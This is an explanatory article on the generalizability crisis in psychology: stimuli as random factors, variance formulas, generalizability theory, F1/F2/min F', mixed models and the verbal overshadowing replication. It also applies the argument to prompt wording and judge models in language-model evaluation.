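# The generalizability crisis: treating experimental stimuli and AI prompts as random factors

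## Why a few stimuli cannot support a general claim

The generalizability crisis arises in psychology and neighbouring fields when researchers test a broad claim with a few specific materials, then state the conclusion as though other materials would have given the same result. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni named the problem in *The generalizability crisis*, though Herbert Clark had described it in 1973 for experiments on words. Research on language models has the same problem when a finding depends on the wording of a prompt, the text that a user or researcher gives the model.

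Suppose a psychologist publishes an experiment under the title "People Are More Honest with Friends than with Strangers". A thousand participants each read two short invented stories. In one, a friend pays too much of a shared restaurant bill. In the other, a shop assistant hands over too much change. Participants rate how likely they would be to point out the mistake, and they give the friend story higher ratings, with a p-value far below 0.05. The title makes a general claim about friends and strangers, but the experiment tested only one situation with each. The difference may have nothing to do with friendship. Participants might care less about a shop's money than about a person's, or find it awkward to walk back to a till. Adding ten thousand participants would not rule out these explanations, because they would all read the same two stories.

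### Fixed and random factors

The title is a *verbal hypothesis*, a claim in ordinary words that covers far more situations than any one experiment. The vignettes, instructions and rating scale together are its *operationalization*, the concrete task, materials and measure used to test the claim. Each vignette is a *stimulus*, the general term for a word, picture, question or scenario that researchers show to a participant or a model.

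A *fixed factor* is a design variable whose levels are the only ones the conclusion is about. Friend versus stranger is fixed here, since the psychologist isn't asking about any other relationship. A *random factor* is one whose levels the researcher treats as a sample from a larger population that the conclusion should cover. Participants are the standard example, because the conclusion is meant to apply to people beyond the thousand in the study. Whether the stories are fixed or random depends on the claim. They would be fixed if the claim were only about these two stories, but the title makes a general claim, so they have to be treated as random. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2017), writing about tests of implicit attitudes, note that when an analysis ignores stimulus variation, its results generalize to other participants but only with exactly the same stimuli.

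Two factors are *crossed* if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. In the honesty study, participants and stories are crossed because every participant reads both stories. One factor is *nested* in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. The restaurant story occurs only in the friend condition, so stories are nested in condition.

A *variance component* is the share of variation in the results that comes from one source. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 photographed faces. Differences in the judges' average ratings made up 15% of the variance, and differences between the faces made up 26%. Another 33% came from particular judges liking particular faces, and the remaining 26% was error. A *mixed model* is a regression that contains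 both fixed and random factors. It estimates components like these and uses the relevant ones to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between conditions. According to Judd and colleagues, researchers more commonly average each participant's responses over the stimuli and run a t-test on the averages, with participants as the only random factor.

### The variance of a difference between conditions

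The psychologist could improve the study by writing m stories about friends and m different stories about strangers, and having each of n participants rate all 2m. The estimate, D, is the average rating of the friend stories minus the average rating of the stranger stories. How much would D vary if someone repeated the study with new people and new stories?

Each rating is a sum of parts, and each part adds something to the variance of D or drops out.

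- The participant's general level drops out. Some people call themselves honest whatever the story, but everyone rates stories of both kinds, so the subtraction removes it.
- The participant's own friend–stranger difference stays. Call the variance of these personal differences P, the participant-by-condition variance. Averaging over n people leaves P/n.
- Each story has an offset, up or down, that it would have whoever read it. Call the variance of the offsets S, the stimulus variance. The average offset of m stories has variance S/m. D is the difference between two such averages, and variances of independent quantities add even when one subtracts the quantities, so the contribution is 2S/m.
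- Whatever is left in a single rating is residual, with variance E. Each condition contains nm ratings, which gives 2E/(nm).

Putting these together:

Var(D) = P/n + 2S/m + 2E/(nm)

Judd and colleagues give an equivalent expression for this design. E includes each person's particular reaction to each story, because each person rates each story only once and the data can't separate that reaction from the rest of E. The number of participants divides the first and third terms but does not appear in the middle one, so even with infinitely many participants, the variance of D would still be 2S/m.

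Suppose the verbal hypothesis is false, so that ratings for friends and strangers have the same average over all the stories one might write. Let n = 1,000, m = 4, P = 0.2, S = 0.10 and E = 0.8. The three terms are then 0.0002, 0.05 and 0.0004, which sum to 0.0506. The standard error of D is the square root of this sum, about 0.225.

The t-test on participant averages estimates uncertainty from how much the friend–stranger difference varies from person to person. A story's offset shifts everybody's average by the same amount, so it doesn't add to that variation, and the middle term drops out of the calculation. The resulting standard error is the square root of 0.0006, or about 0.024. A researcher who relies on it will call any difference larger than about 0.048 in either direction significant at the 5% level. But the real standard deviation of D is 0.225, so D passes that threshold about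 83% of the time.

The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Participants (n) | Stories per condition (m) | Standard error ignoring stories | Correct standard error | False positives in a nominal 5% test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | 0.077 | 0.237 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.024 | 0.225 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.224 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.072 | 67% |

Recruiting more people makes a test that ignores differences between stories more misleading. The correct standard error hardly changes, but the one this test uses keeps shrinking, so the researcher becomes more confident in a difference that arose by chance from the stories used. Increasing the number of stories per condition from 4 to 40 cuts the correct standard error by about two thirds, but this test still gives a false positive 67% of the time.

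The finding is a false positive only as a claim about friends and strangers in general. The eight stories really do differ, and another thousand people would rate them in much the same way.

The example's value of S = 0.10 is, if anything, low. It is an eighth of the residual variance, while the corresponding ratio in the study of faces was close to a half (26% for faces, against 59% for error and individual taste together). In brain imaging, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that standardized effects often fell by half or more once the analysis treated stimuli as random. In a survey of 100 articles from that field, over 60% had designs that clearly called for such an analysis.

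### The same stimuli in both conditions

The psychologist could instead write each story once and change only a few words, so that a friend overpays in one version and a stranger in the other. Stories are now crossed with condition. If the restaurant story draws high ratings in general, it does so on both sides of the subtraction, and the offset cancels. What doesn't cancel is that friendship may matter more in some stories than in others. Write C for the variance of the true friend–stranger difference from story to story, the stimulus-by-condition variance. Then, with m stories in all:

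Var(D) = P/n + C/m + 2E/(nm)

This design is nearly always better, and Judd and colleagues recommend it to anyone who has the choice. But its standard error still includes a term that adding participants does not reduce. With C = 0.02, a fifth of the earlier stimulus variance, and everything else unchanged, the correct standard error is 0.075. The test that ignores stories again gives a standard error of 0.024, and its false-positive rate is 52%.

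This second formula usually applies when researchers run a language model on the same set of scenarios with and without a manipulation, such as an added sentence about who will read the answer. The scenarios are the stimuli, and repeated runs are roughly equivalent to participants. Ten thousand runs on four scenarios will measure the effect of the added sentence in those four scenarios very precisely, but researchers need more scenarios to estimate precisely how much the effect varies between scenarios.

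### What a mixed model can repair

In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) proposed mixed models as the general remedy and used several well-known data sets to show how much bias comes from leaving out one of the random factors. In the honesty example, a mixed model restores the middle term and uses a stricter cut-off. Eight stories give only a rough estimate of how much stories vary, so D has to exceed about 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96. With four stories per condition, D has to exceed about 0.55.

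A test that treats the stories as random therefore has little power when there are few of them. If the true difference were 0.3, a study with 1,000 participants and four stories per condition would detect it only about a fifth of the time. With 40 stories per condition, it would do so about 98% of the time. In general, as Judd and colleagues show, when the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants can raise the chance of detecting a real effect only to a limit below 100%. They note that this surprises many researchers, who tend to use many more participants than stimuli. In one meta-analysis of research on judging deception, studies averaged 80 participants and 12 targets.

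A study can use more stimuli without requiring more responses from each participant. If 30 participants each give 15 responses, a fully crossed design uses 15 stimuli, while giving each participant a different set uses 450. If 450 are too many to find, three groups of ten participants, each with a different set of 15 stimuli, use 45. Researchers can also reduce S by making the stimuli more alike, as face researchers do when they edit out facial hair, but the conclusion then covers only faces edited in the same way.

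The original study used only one story per condition, so no analysis can separate the effect of the condition from the difference between the two stories. Separating them requires a new design.

A more basic objection is that the stimuli are rarely a random sample. The formulas assume a random draw from some population, but hardly anyone draws stories at random; researchers write a few that seem suitable. The methods blog Data Colada criticizes papers on stimulus selection for calling for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli while paying little or no attention to how researchers should choose them. It argues for putting internal validity first, by choosing stimuli so that any effect comes from the hypothesized cause. This objection has force because forty stories in which every stranger is a shop assistant would give a small standard error and the wrong answer, since a feature shared by all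 the stories adds no variation between them. But good selection doesn't remove the middle term, and a researcher who has chosen four excellent stories still has to say what they are examples of.

### Generalizability theory

Educational testers arrived at the same arithmetic by studying test scores. A pupil's mark for an essay depends on the pupil, the topic and who marks it. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory* for such scores in a 1972 book. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the theory's starting point, which is that people who use a score almost never care about the particular questions or tester, because others would have served just as well. Users want the person's average over all acceptable conditions, which Cronbach and colleagues called the universe score.

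A *facet* is a condition of measurement, such as the item, the rater or the prompt, that the researcher could have chosen differently. In a generalizability study, or G study, the researcher measures a sample of people at a sample of levels of each facet, preferably fully crossed, and estimates a variance component for every source of variation and every combination of sources. In a decision study, or D study, the researcher then uses those estimates to project how precise the scores would be with other numbers of items or raters. To do this, the researcher divides each component by the number of levels over which the new design averages, which is the same division by n and m as before.

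The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between the people or things measured:

coefficient = person variance / (person variance + error variance)

The generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1. Its error variance is the sum of the person-by-facet interaction components, each divided by the number of conditions sampled from that facet, plus the residual.

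Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example of a writing test. The variance between people is 0.25. Another 0.15 comes from different people doing better on different essay topics, 0.04 from raters ranking people differently, and 0.12 is residual. With one topic and one rater, the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.56, or about 0.45. With three topics and two raters, the error terms shrink to 0.15/3, 0.04/2 and 0.12/6, and the coefficient rises to 0.74.

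That coefficient suits comparisons between people who all had the same topics and raters. If the absolute score matters, as with a pass mark, differences in topic difficulty and rater harshness also count as error. The coefficient that includes this error, the *index of dependability*, is 0.68 for the same design.

A projection can show that effort is misdirected. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives one set of estimates with a person-by-task component of 0.493 and a person-by-rater component of zero. Five tasks with three raters each require fifteen ratings per person and give a coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater require only ten ratings and give 0.82.

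The theory applies to language models with little change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt variants (wordings meant to ask a model the same thing) as random. The variance of an average score then includes the item variance divided by the number of items and the prompt variance divided by the number of prompts. If a researcher uses only one prompt, adding items does not reduce the prompt term. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

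Messing also ran projections for a 141-item safety benchmark, where judge models (language models that score other models' output) accounted for most of the variance. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

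In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had eleven language models read 189 interviews and estimate the severity of each person's depression, using five wordings of the request and several answer formats. Stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5% of the variance in scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0%. Dependability was 0.11 with one model, one wording and one format. Averaging over all eleven models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to 0.53.

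Lin treats the model as a facet and averages over it, whereas Messing treats the judge model as fixed, reasoning that researchers usually pick a judge deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of judges. Both choices are legitimate. As Brennan stresses, the investigator decides which conditions are acceptable, so a reader with a different set in mind can't simply reuse the coefficient.

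Shavelson and Webb call variance components the Achilles heel of generalizability theory because samples of the usual size give poor estimates of them, which can even be negative. Adding facets to a crossed design generally makes the estimates worse. A pilot with three prompts provides very little information about how much prompts vary, so any projection from it should have a wide margin of error.

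### Replication and generalization

Suppose the psychologist in the false-positive example, with 1,000 participants and four stories per condition, finds a significant difference using the ordinary t-test. A second laboratory then repeats the study with 1,000 new people, the same eight stories and the same test. It will find a significant difference in the same direction about 94% of the time, even though the verbal hypothesis is false. If it writes eight new stories instead, it will find a significant difference in the same direction about 42% of the time, and in the opposite direction equally often.

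Failure to replicate with the same materials and failure to generalize to new ones therefore point to different faults. If the result changes with the same stories, the original may have been a fluke of the people sampled, or the procedure may have changed. If it changes only with new stories, the original result may still be sound for the old ones. Repeating the result with the old stories is no evidence that the claim in the title is true.

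Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should draw a new but comparable sample of stimuli, just as it draws new participants, and that this sample often needs to be larger than the original. They also discuss adding new stimuli to the old ones, so that a researcher can test in one study whether the original result holds and whether it extends to other stimuli. As a warning, they cite the risky shift, the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier choices than their members would make alone. Nearly all studies of it used the same set of stimuli, which researchers later found to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiments with that set could not have revealed the problem, however many people took part.

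## Word lists in reading experiments

Psychologists first argued about treating stimuli as random factors in research on reading and memory, where the stimuli are words. E. B. Coleman pointed out in 1964 that these studies tested whether a result would hold for other participants but not for other words. The R-bloggers post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes that the problem became prominent only with a later paper by Herbert Clark.

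In 1973, Clark called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". When researchers compare 20 nouns with 20 verbs, for example, the words are a sample, just as the participants are.

Clark reanalysed several published experiments, including one by Rubenstein, Garfield and Millikan (1970) that used lexical decision, a task in which participants see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is an English word. Participants recognized common words faster than rare ones, and words with several meanings faster than words with one. Millis and Button (1989) report in *The effect of polysemy on lexical decision time* that when Clark treated both participants and words as random, the effect of frequency remained but the effect of multiple meanings disappeared. Forster and Bednall (1976) found the same pattern in a new experiment.

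Clark also concluded that the differences found in a 1971 experiment by Rubenstein and others, on whether readers convert print into sounds, could not be generalized beyond the items used. *A Methodological Critique of Fleming's Alternative for Phonemic Encoding* points out that Fleming had based a rival theory on response times to 69 nonwords from the same experiment, so that theory had the same weakness.

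### F1, F2 and min F'

An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the difference that chance alone would produce. With two conditions, it is the square of the t statistic.

A researcher runs the by-participants test, F1, by averaging each person's response times over the words in each condition, then checking how consistent the difference between conditions is from person to person. The researcher runs the by-items test, F2, by averaging each word's times over the participants, then checking how consistent the difference is from word to word. A significant F1 supports a conclusion about new people reading the same words, while a significant F2 supports one about the same people reading new words.

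Clark wanted a test for new people reading new words. The statistic for this, F', is laborious to calculate, but F1 and F2 give a lower bound for it:

min F' = F1·F2 / (F1 + F2)

The formula is easier to understand when inverted, as 1/min F' = 1/F1 + 1/F2. Here 1/F1 is the uncertainty from the participants and 1/F2 is the uncertainty from the words, both relative to the squared size of the effect. They add up much as the participant and stimulus terms do in the variance formula for the honesty study. Each also contains the residual term, so the sum counts it twice, which is why min F' tends to be somewhat smaller than F'.

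Suppose 30 participants read 80 words, 40 in each condition, with F1 = 9 and F2 = 4. Both results are significant, with p-values of about 0.006 and just under 0.05. But min F' is 36/13, or about 2.8, which is below the 3.9 or so needed for significance at the 5% level. The difference is three standard errors from zero if only participants vary, two if only words vary, and less than 1.7 if both vary.

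Min F' is always smaller than both F1 and F2, and it is half their value when the two are equal. A low min F' can result from weak evidence across either participants or words. In their first experiment, Millis and Button showed 18 students 20 words with one meaning and 20 words with four or five. The students recognized the words with more meanings 87 milliseconds faster on average. F2, the test across words, was highly significant at 21.93, but F1, the test across participants, was only 3.15 and min F' was 2.75, so the experiment did not establish the effect for people in general.

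In the second experiment, Millis and Button asked a separate group to write down every meaning they could think of for each word, instead of counting the first meanings that came to people's minds. Responses to words with many meanings on this count were 139 milliseconds faster than responses to words with few. F1 was 280.23, F2 was 36.34 and min F' was 32.17, far above the threshold for significance. So the effect that disappeared in Clark's reanalysis appeared again with different words and a different measure. Clark had shown that the 1970 data were too weak to support the general claim, but he had not shown that the claim was false.

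Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, describe how the field reacted to Clark. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report min F', but it never required min F' to be significant, because many researchers thought the test too strict. Researchers usually accepted an effect if F1 and F2 were both significant. As the example with 9 and 4 shows, such an effect can still fail the test that accounts for both sources of variation together.

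The researchers who thought min F' was too strict were partly right. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. But min F' was very conservative when words differed little, or when the effect differed little between participants, because it counts residual uncertainty twice. If people and words hardly varied at all, nearly all the uncertainty would be residual, and min F' would be about half what it should be.

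### Words that nobody drew at random

Wike and Church objected in 1976 that researchers do not draw their words at random from the language, so they have no basis for using a statistic that assumes random sampling. Clark, Cohen, Smith and Keppel published a reply the same year.

The objection is correct about how researchers choose words, but it applies equally to participants. Most are students who signed up for a study, yet hardly anyone concludes that a psychologist should analyse them as the only people of interest. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni suggests choosing between fixed and random effects pragmatically, according to which idealization is closer to the truth. Twenty nouns are closer to a sample of nouns than to all nouns. But for a claim about the days of the week, a researcher can use all seven, and correcting for sampling would then be a mistake.

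Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) raised a more technical objection in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. Schuurman (2011) summarizes the argument in seminar slides. Researchers often keep chance differences between words from biasing F1, either by *matching* the two lists on properties such as length and frequency, or by *counterbalancing*, which means showing each word in one condition to half the participants and in the other condition to the rest. If they do this carefully, F1 is enough. If they can't, or aren't sure they did it well, they should calculate min F'. On this view, the convention of requiring both F1 and F2 isn't justified in either case.

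Counterbalancing cancels each word's offset, as in the crossed version of the honesty study, but the manipulation may still work better on some words than on others. Barr and colleagues simulated counterbalanced experiments with 24 participants in which the effect averaged zero but varied from word to word. Using F1 alone gave false positives 18% of the time with 12 words and 14% with 24 words. So F1 is adequate for a counterbalanced experiment only if the effect is nearly the same for every word, and few researchers have reason to assume that before they have checked.

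### Choosing matched subsets

Researchers who match two lists face a further problem, because they can usually do it in a great many ways. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, measured how much the choice matters. About 30 people tried to identify each of 1,081 recorded one-syllable words, played while six people talked in the background. With results for the whole set, the team could check what a researcher would have found with any smaller selection.

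They looked at each word's frequency, its number of competitors and its clustering coefficient. Competitors are words that differ by a single sound, as "bar", "core" and "call" do from "car". The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a word's competitors that are also competitors of each other. Earlier studies with matched lists had reported that words with high clustering are harder to recognize.

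The team had a computer draw 5,000 pairs of lists for each property. One list had 50 words from the upper half of the range and the other had 50 from the lower half. In the pairs for competitors, the two lists had nearly the same average frequency, and in the pairs for clustering, they also had nearly the same average number of competitors. The team then ran a t-test on each pair.

| Property of the word | Significant results in 5,000 pairs of lists | Effect in all 1,081 words |
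| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 3,632 (73%) | Yes |
| Number of competitors | 2,690 (54%) | Yes |
| Clustering coefficient | 105 (2%) | None detected |

Of the 105 significant results for clustering, 41 were in one direction and 64 in the other, so the larger set provides no support for the published conclusion. Competitors do have a real effect, but almost half of the researchers who tested it with a single pair of lists of this size would have missed it.

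The 2% figure is below the 5% that a t-test should produce when there is no effect, probably because matched lists differ by chance less than independently drawn ones, as Raaijmakers and colleagues had noticed. If so, matching doesn't add false positives when a computer picks the words blindly.

But people usually pick the words, and they may have hunches about which will work. To see how much selection could matter, Liben-Nowell and colleagues also used the recognition scores to search for the most extreme lists. For all three properties, they found one pair of matched lists with a strong positive effect and another with a strong negative effect. Real experimenters choose words before seeing any scores, so these results are an upper limit on the effect of selection, not an estimate of its usual size. Still, a reader who sees only the final lists cannot tell how the experimenter chose them.

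The team recommends using more words, chosen at random across the whole range, and analysing frequency or clustering as a continuous variable instead of splitting it into high and low. Even on the matched lists, the t-test missed real effects two to three times as often as a regression did.

### Crossed mixed models

Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, had similarly argued against splitting numerical variables into categories and for replacing F1, F2 and the F' statistics with multilevel models, another name for mixed models. In 2008, Baayen, Davidson and Bates published what became the standard introduction to these models for language researchers. A mixed model with crossed random effects for participants and words replaces the two tests with one. It handles missing responses better, and researchers no longer have to decide what it means when F1 is significant and F2 is not.

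The researcher has to decide which variation to include. A *random intercept* for words allows responses to be slower overall for some words than for others. A *random slope* for words allows the effect of the manipulation to be larger for some words than for others. Participants can have random intercepts and slopes too. In an invented example from Barr and colleagues, the average participant responds 40 milliseconds faster to one type of word than the other, but one participant shows a difference of 134 milliseconds. An intercept can't represent that larger effect, because it shifts all of a person's responses by the same amount.

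Many researchers left the slopes out. Barr and colleagues surveyed 20 articles in the *Journal of Memory and Language* that used mixed models. Six used only random intercepts, without giving a reason, and another six did not report which random terms they included. Only three used what Barr and colleagues call the *maximal* model, which includes every random intercept and slope the design calls for.

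To find out how much this matters, they simulated experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 words, generating 100,000 data sets for each design. The table gives the share of data sets with a significant result at the 5% level when the true average effect was zero.

| Analysis | Different words in each condition (12 / 24 words) | Same words in both conditions (12 / 24 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
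| F1 alone | 42% / 34% | 18% / 14% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 6% / 8% | 6% / 7% |
| min F' | 4% / 5% | 3% / 3% |
| Mixed model, random intercepts only | 10% / 11% | 44% / 50% |
| Mixed model, maximal | 7% / 6% | 6% / 6% |

The old convention of requiring both F1 and F2 did fairly well on average, although its error rate rose with more words, while that of the maximal model fell. Surprisingly, when the same words appeared in both conditions, the intercepts-only model was wrong up to half the time, far more often than F1, which takes no account of words. F1 allows the effect to differ between participants, whereas the intercepts-only model assumes that the effect is identical for every person and every word, and so treats each response as independent evidence about it. A researcher could therefore truthfully report a mixed model with random effects for participants and words when the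 test's error rate was close to 50%.

The maximal model also detected real effects more often than min F'. With 24 words in both conditions, it found a true effect 61% of the time, compared with 51% for min F'. Part of that gap comes from the maximal model's slightly higher error rate, but its detection rate was still 59% after a correction for this.

### How many random terms to include

Barr and colleagues recommended the maximal model as the gold standard for testing hypotheses fixed in advance, under the slogan "keep it maximal". Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues replied in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) that the maximal model reduces statistical power when the random slopes vary little, and complained that journals and reviewers had begun to enforce the slogan.

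The simulated experiment had 50 participants, 20 words and a true effect of 25 milliseconds. In the first version, the effect was the same for every participant and word, so the slopes in the maximal model were unnecessary. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time and the intercepts-only model 46% of the time. With no true effect, the maximal model gave false positives only 3% of the time, so the test was stricter than the researcher had intended.

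Matuschek and colleagues then let the effect vary across people and words. As a compromise, they started with the maximal model and removed random terms one at a time until the fit became significantly worse, using a threshold of 0.2 so that terms weren't dropped too readily. This procedure had more power than the maximal model when the effect's standard deviation across people and words was below about 40 milliseconds. Its false-positive rate went above 5%, but not far above the maximal model's highest rate. When the effect varied a lot, the procedure nearly always kept the maximal model. With 30 participants and 10 words, the gain in power was larger and extended to standard deviations of about 90 milliseconds.

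Barr and colleagues had also tried choosing the random terms from the data and found little or no gain in power. The two sets of simulations differ in how much the effect varies. Barr and colleagues drew the variance of the slopes and the residual variance from the same range, so the two were equal on average. In the simulations by Matuschek and colleagues, the variance of each slope was at most 16% of the residual variance. A researcher therefore gains almost nothing by dropping terms from the maximal model if real effects vary as much as Barr and colleagues assumed, but can detect more effects by doing so if they vary much less.

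Nobody in this dispute defends using only random intercepts by default. When the claim is general, leaving out necessary random slopes is a worse mistake than including unnecessary ones. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, leaving out necessary slopes raised the false positive rate to between 44% and 50%. Including unnecessary slopes reduced power by about nine percentage points in the case that Matuschek and colleagues designed to be the worst for the maximal model. An experiment with ten words also provides little information about whether the effect varies between words, so failing to detect variation is weak evidence that there is none.

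Researchers sometimes have to leave out random terms because a model with many of them may fail to reach a stable solution. Liben-Nowell and colleagues left out random slopes for participants for this reason, and acknowledged that doing so could increase false positives. Barr and colleagues found that simplifying the model by dropping only the correlations between intercepts and slopes left error rates and power almost unchanged.

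### Photographs of faces and the ceiling on power

Social psychologists often use photographs the way reading researchers use words. A study of racial attitudes might show participants a dozen Black faces and a dozen White faces and compare the responses. Each face belongs to only one category, so the design matches reading experiments that use different words in each condition, where F1 alone gave false positives 34% to 42% of the time. The field's usual t-test on participant averages is equivalent to F1. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommended mixed models to social psychologists, drawing on Clark's argument and the method that language researchers had since adopted.

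Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd later applied such models to large data sets from three common tests of implicit attitudes. The traditional test statistics were about 60% too large. Correcting for that would reduce a t of 3.2, which looks like strong evidence, to 2.0, which is barely significant. Brain-imaging researchers have also run separate tests by participant and by stimulus. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* says this is better than ignoring stimuli but no substitute for a model with both factors, because it doesn't keep the false-positive rate at the intended level.

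Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that, even with a mixed model, a fixed number of stimuli limits statistical power however many people take part. A lexical decision experiment with unlimited participants would in effect still be comparing two small groups of words.

Suppose that people truly read words of one type 40 milliseconds faster on average than words of another, and that reading times for words of the same type vary with a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds. With 10 words of each type, the chance of a significant result can't rise above about 19%, however many people take part. The maximum is 34% with 20 words of each type and 60% with 40. Reaching 80% would take 64 words of each type with infinitely many participants, and more in a real experiment.

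The ceiling on power is higher if the same words can appear in both conditions, because it then depends only on how much the effect varies from word to word. Even if the effect had a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds across words, which is large for an average effect of 40 milliseconds, 20 words would allow power of up to about 56%. Ten words of each type, also 20 in total, allowed only 19%. Researchers can't always use this design, though. They can print the same word in two typefaces, but they can't make a common noun such as "table" rare or use one photograph to show two different people.

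## One crime video and the verbal overshadowing effect

Researchers in the reading experiments had at least ten or twenty words to generalize from, but some well-known findings in psychology come from a single stimulus. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed participants a video of a simulated bank robbery. Half then described the robber in writing, while the other half did an unrelated writing task. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a photo lineup, those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this the *verbal overshadowing effect*. Other researchers had cited their article more than 600 times by 2014. The finding matters to police because they routinely ask witnesses for descriptions.

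Yarkoni made this experiment the main example in *The generalizability crisis*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2022 with a set of commentaries. By then, 31 laboratories had repeated the experiment with over 2,000 participants and found the effect again. Yarkoni accepted their result for the sake of argument, but objected that every laboratory had used the same video of a robber and the same lineup, so the result barely supported a general claim about describing faces.

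### Thirty-one laboratories and one robber

The laboratories in *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) followed a common procedure that the journal's editors drew up with Schooler, who supplied the original video, lineup and instructions. Each laboratory registered its plan before collecting data. Participants watched the 44-second video. One group spent five minutes describing the robber's appearance in as much detail as possible, while the control group listed countries and their capitals. Everyone also worked on a crossword for 20 minutes. They then looked at eight photographs, one of which showed the robber, and either chose a face or answered "not present".

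The procedure put two tasks in the wrong order by mistake. Participants described the robber straight after the video and then did the crossword, whereas in the 1990 experiment that the editors meant to repeat, the description came after the filler task, just before the lineup. After a laboratory spotted the error, 22 of the teams ran a second study in the intended order.

Participants who gave a description straight after the video identified the robber 4.0 percentage points less often than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). When the description came just before the lineup, the gap was 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5). Every laboratory in this second study found a gap in that direction, from 11 to 29 points, and the estimates varied no more than expected by chance.

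Alogna and colleagues called the effect "robust", and it was robust across laboratories. Teams from ten countries took part, some of them translated the materials, and the result barely depended on which team ran the study. But a police officer might take "robust" to mean that describing a face usually makes it harder to recognize, whoever committed the crime and whoever else is in the lineup. The laboratories all used the same culprit and lineup, so their agreement is no evidence that the effect would hold with different ones.

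The lineup also limits what the result can show about memory. It always included the robber, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. In both studies, among participants who made a mistake, those who had described the robber were more likely than the control group to answer "not present" rather than choose a wrong face. They may have remembered him less well, or describing him may have made them more reluctant to choose anyone. Alogna and colleagues suggest testing this with lineups that leave the robber out.

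### From the hypothesis to the statistical model

Yarkoni's argument has four steps.

1. A verbal hypothesis implies a set of *admissible observations*, meaning all the situations in which a measurement would help to show whether the hypothesis is true. If the claim is that describing a face makes it harder to recognize, the set includes other faces, other lineups, other instructions and other delays.
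2. A statistical model also implies a set of observations. If participants are its only random factor, the set consists of new people going through exactly the same procedure.
3. A researcher who uses that model to support the general claim therefore assumes that nothing else matters. In statistical terms, the variance component for faces is zero, and so are those for lineups, instructions and everything else that stayed the same.
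4. Hardly anyone believes this assumption. The p-value or interval from the model is about a much smaller set of situations than the hypothesis, so the test does not bear on the hypothesis.

Psychologists already accept this reasoning for participants. Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments with the same true effect and analyzed them without accounting for differences between people. Each experiment's interval excluded most of the other experiments' estimates. Adding random effects for participants corrected this, and Yarkoni asks why researchers don't do the same for the other things they generalize over.

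By this argument, the 2014 replication shows only that, for at least one video and one lineup, people find a face harder to recognize after describing it than after listing countries and capitals. Other videos might produce no effect or the opposite effect.

This example is unusual only in how carefully the laboratories tested it. Yarkoni also discusses an experiment that used 40 words related to cleanliness and six moral dilemmas, from which a reader might conclude that cleanliness makes moral judgments less severe. He calls this "fast" generalization, in which researchers assume that a result holds everywhere until someone finds an exception. The "slow" alternative is to assume that it holds only in very similar situations until someone tests others. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein's remark, from the field's earlier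 crisis, that even a result that replicates is unlikely to hold across minor variations in the stimuli.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because how misleading a model is depends on how much variation it leaves out. Yarkoni himself became more cautious about this. The preprint of *The generalizability crisis* asserted that most statistical tests in psychology fail to match the hypotheses they are supposed to test, and that ignoring the problem inflates false positives. The published abstract refers instead to "many applications of statistical inference" and says that ignoring the problem "can" inflate false positives.

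### Yarkoni's reanalysis and its units

To show how the missing variation could affect the result, Yarkoni reanalysed the replication data with an extra random term for everything that the experiment held constant but the hypothesis leaves open, such as the face and the lineup. With only one video, he couldn't estimate the size of this term from the data, so he had to assume a value. With a value of zero, the model is equivalent to a conventional analysis. At 0.05, the 95% interval for the effect includes zero. At 0.5, it runs from about −0.8 to 0.91, which is almost the whole possible range, since a difference between two proportions must lie between −1 and 1.

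Yarkoni labels the assumed values as variances, but they appear to be standard deviations. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the variance of individual answers within a condition can't exceed 0.25. A variance of 0.5 between situations would be at least twice that. It would also correspond to a standard deviation of 0.71 and an interval about 2.8 wide, but Yarkoni reports a width of only 1.7. A standard deviation of 0.5 would give a width of just under 2, which is much closer.

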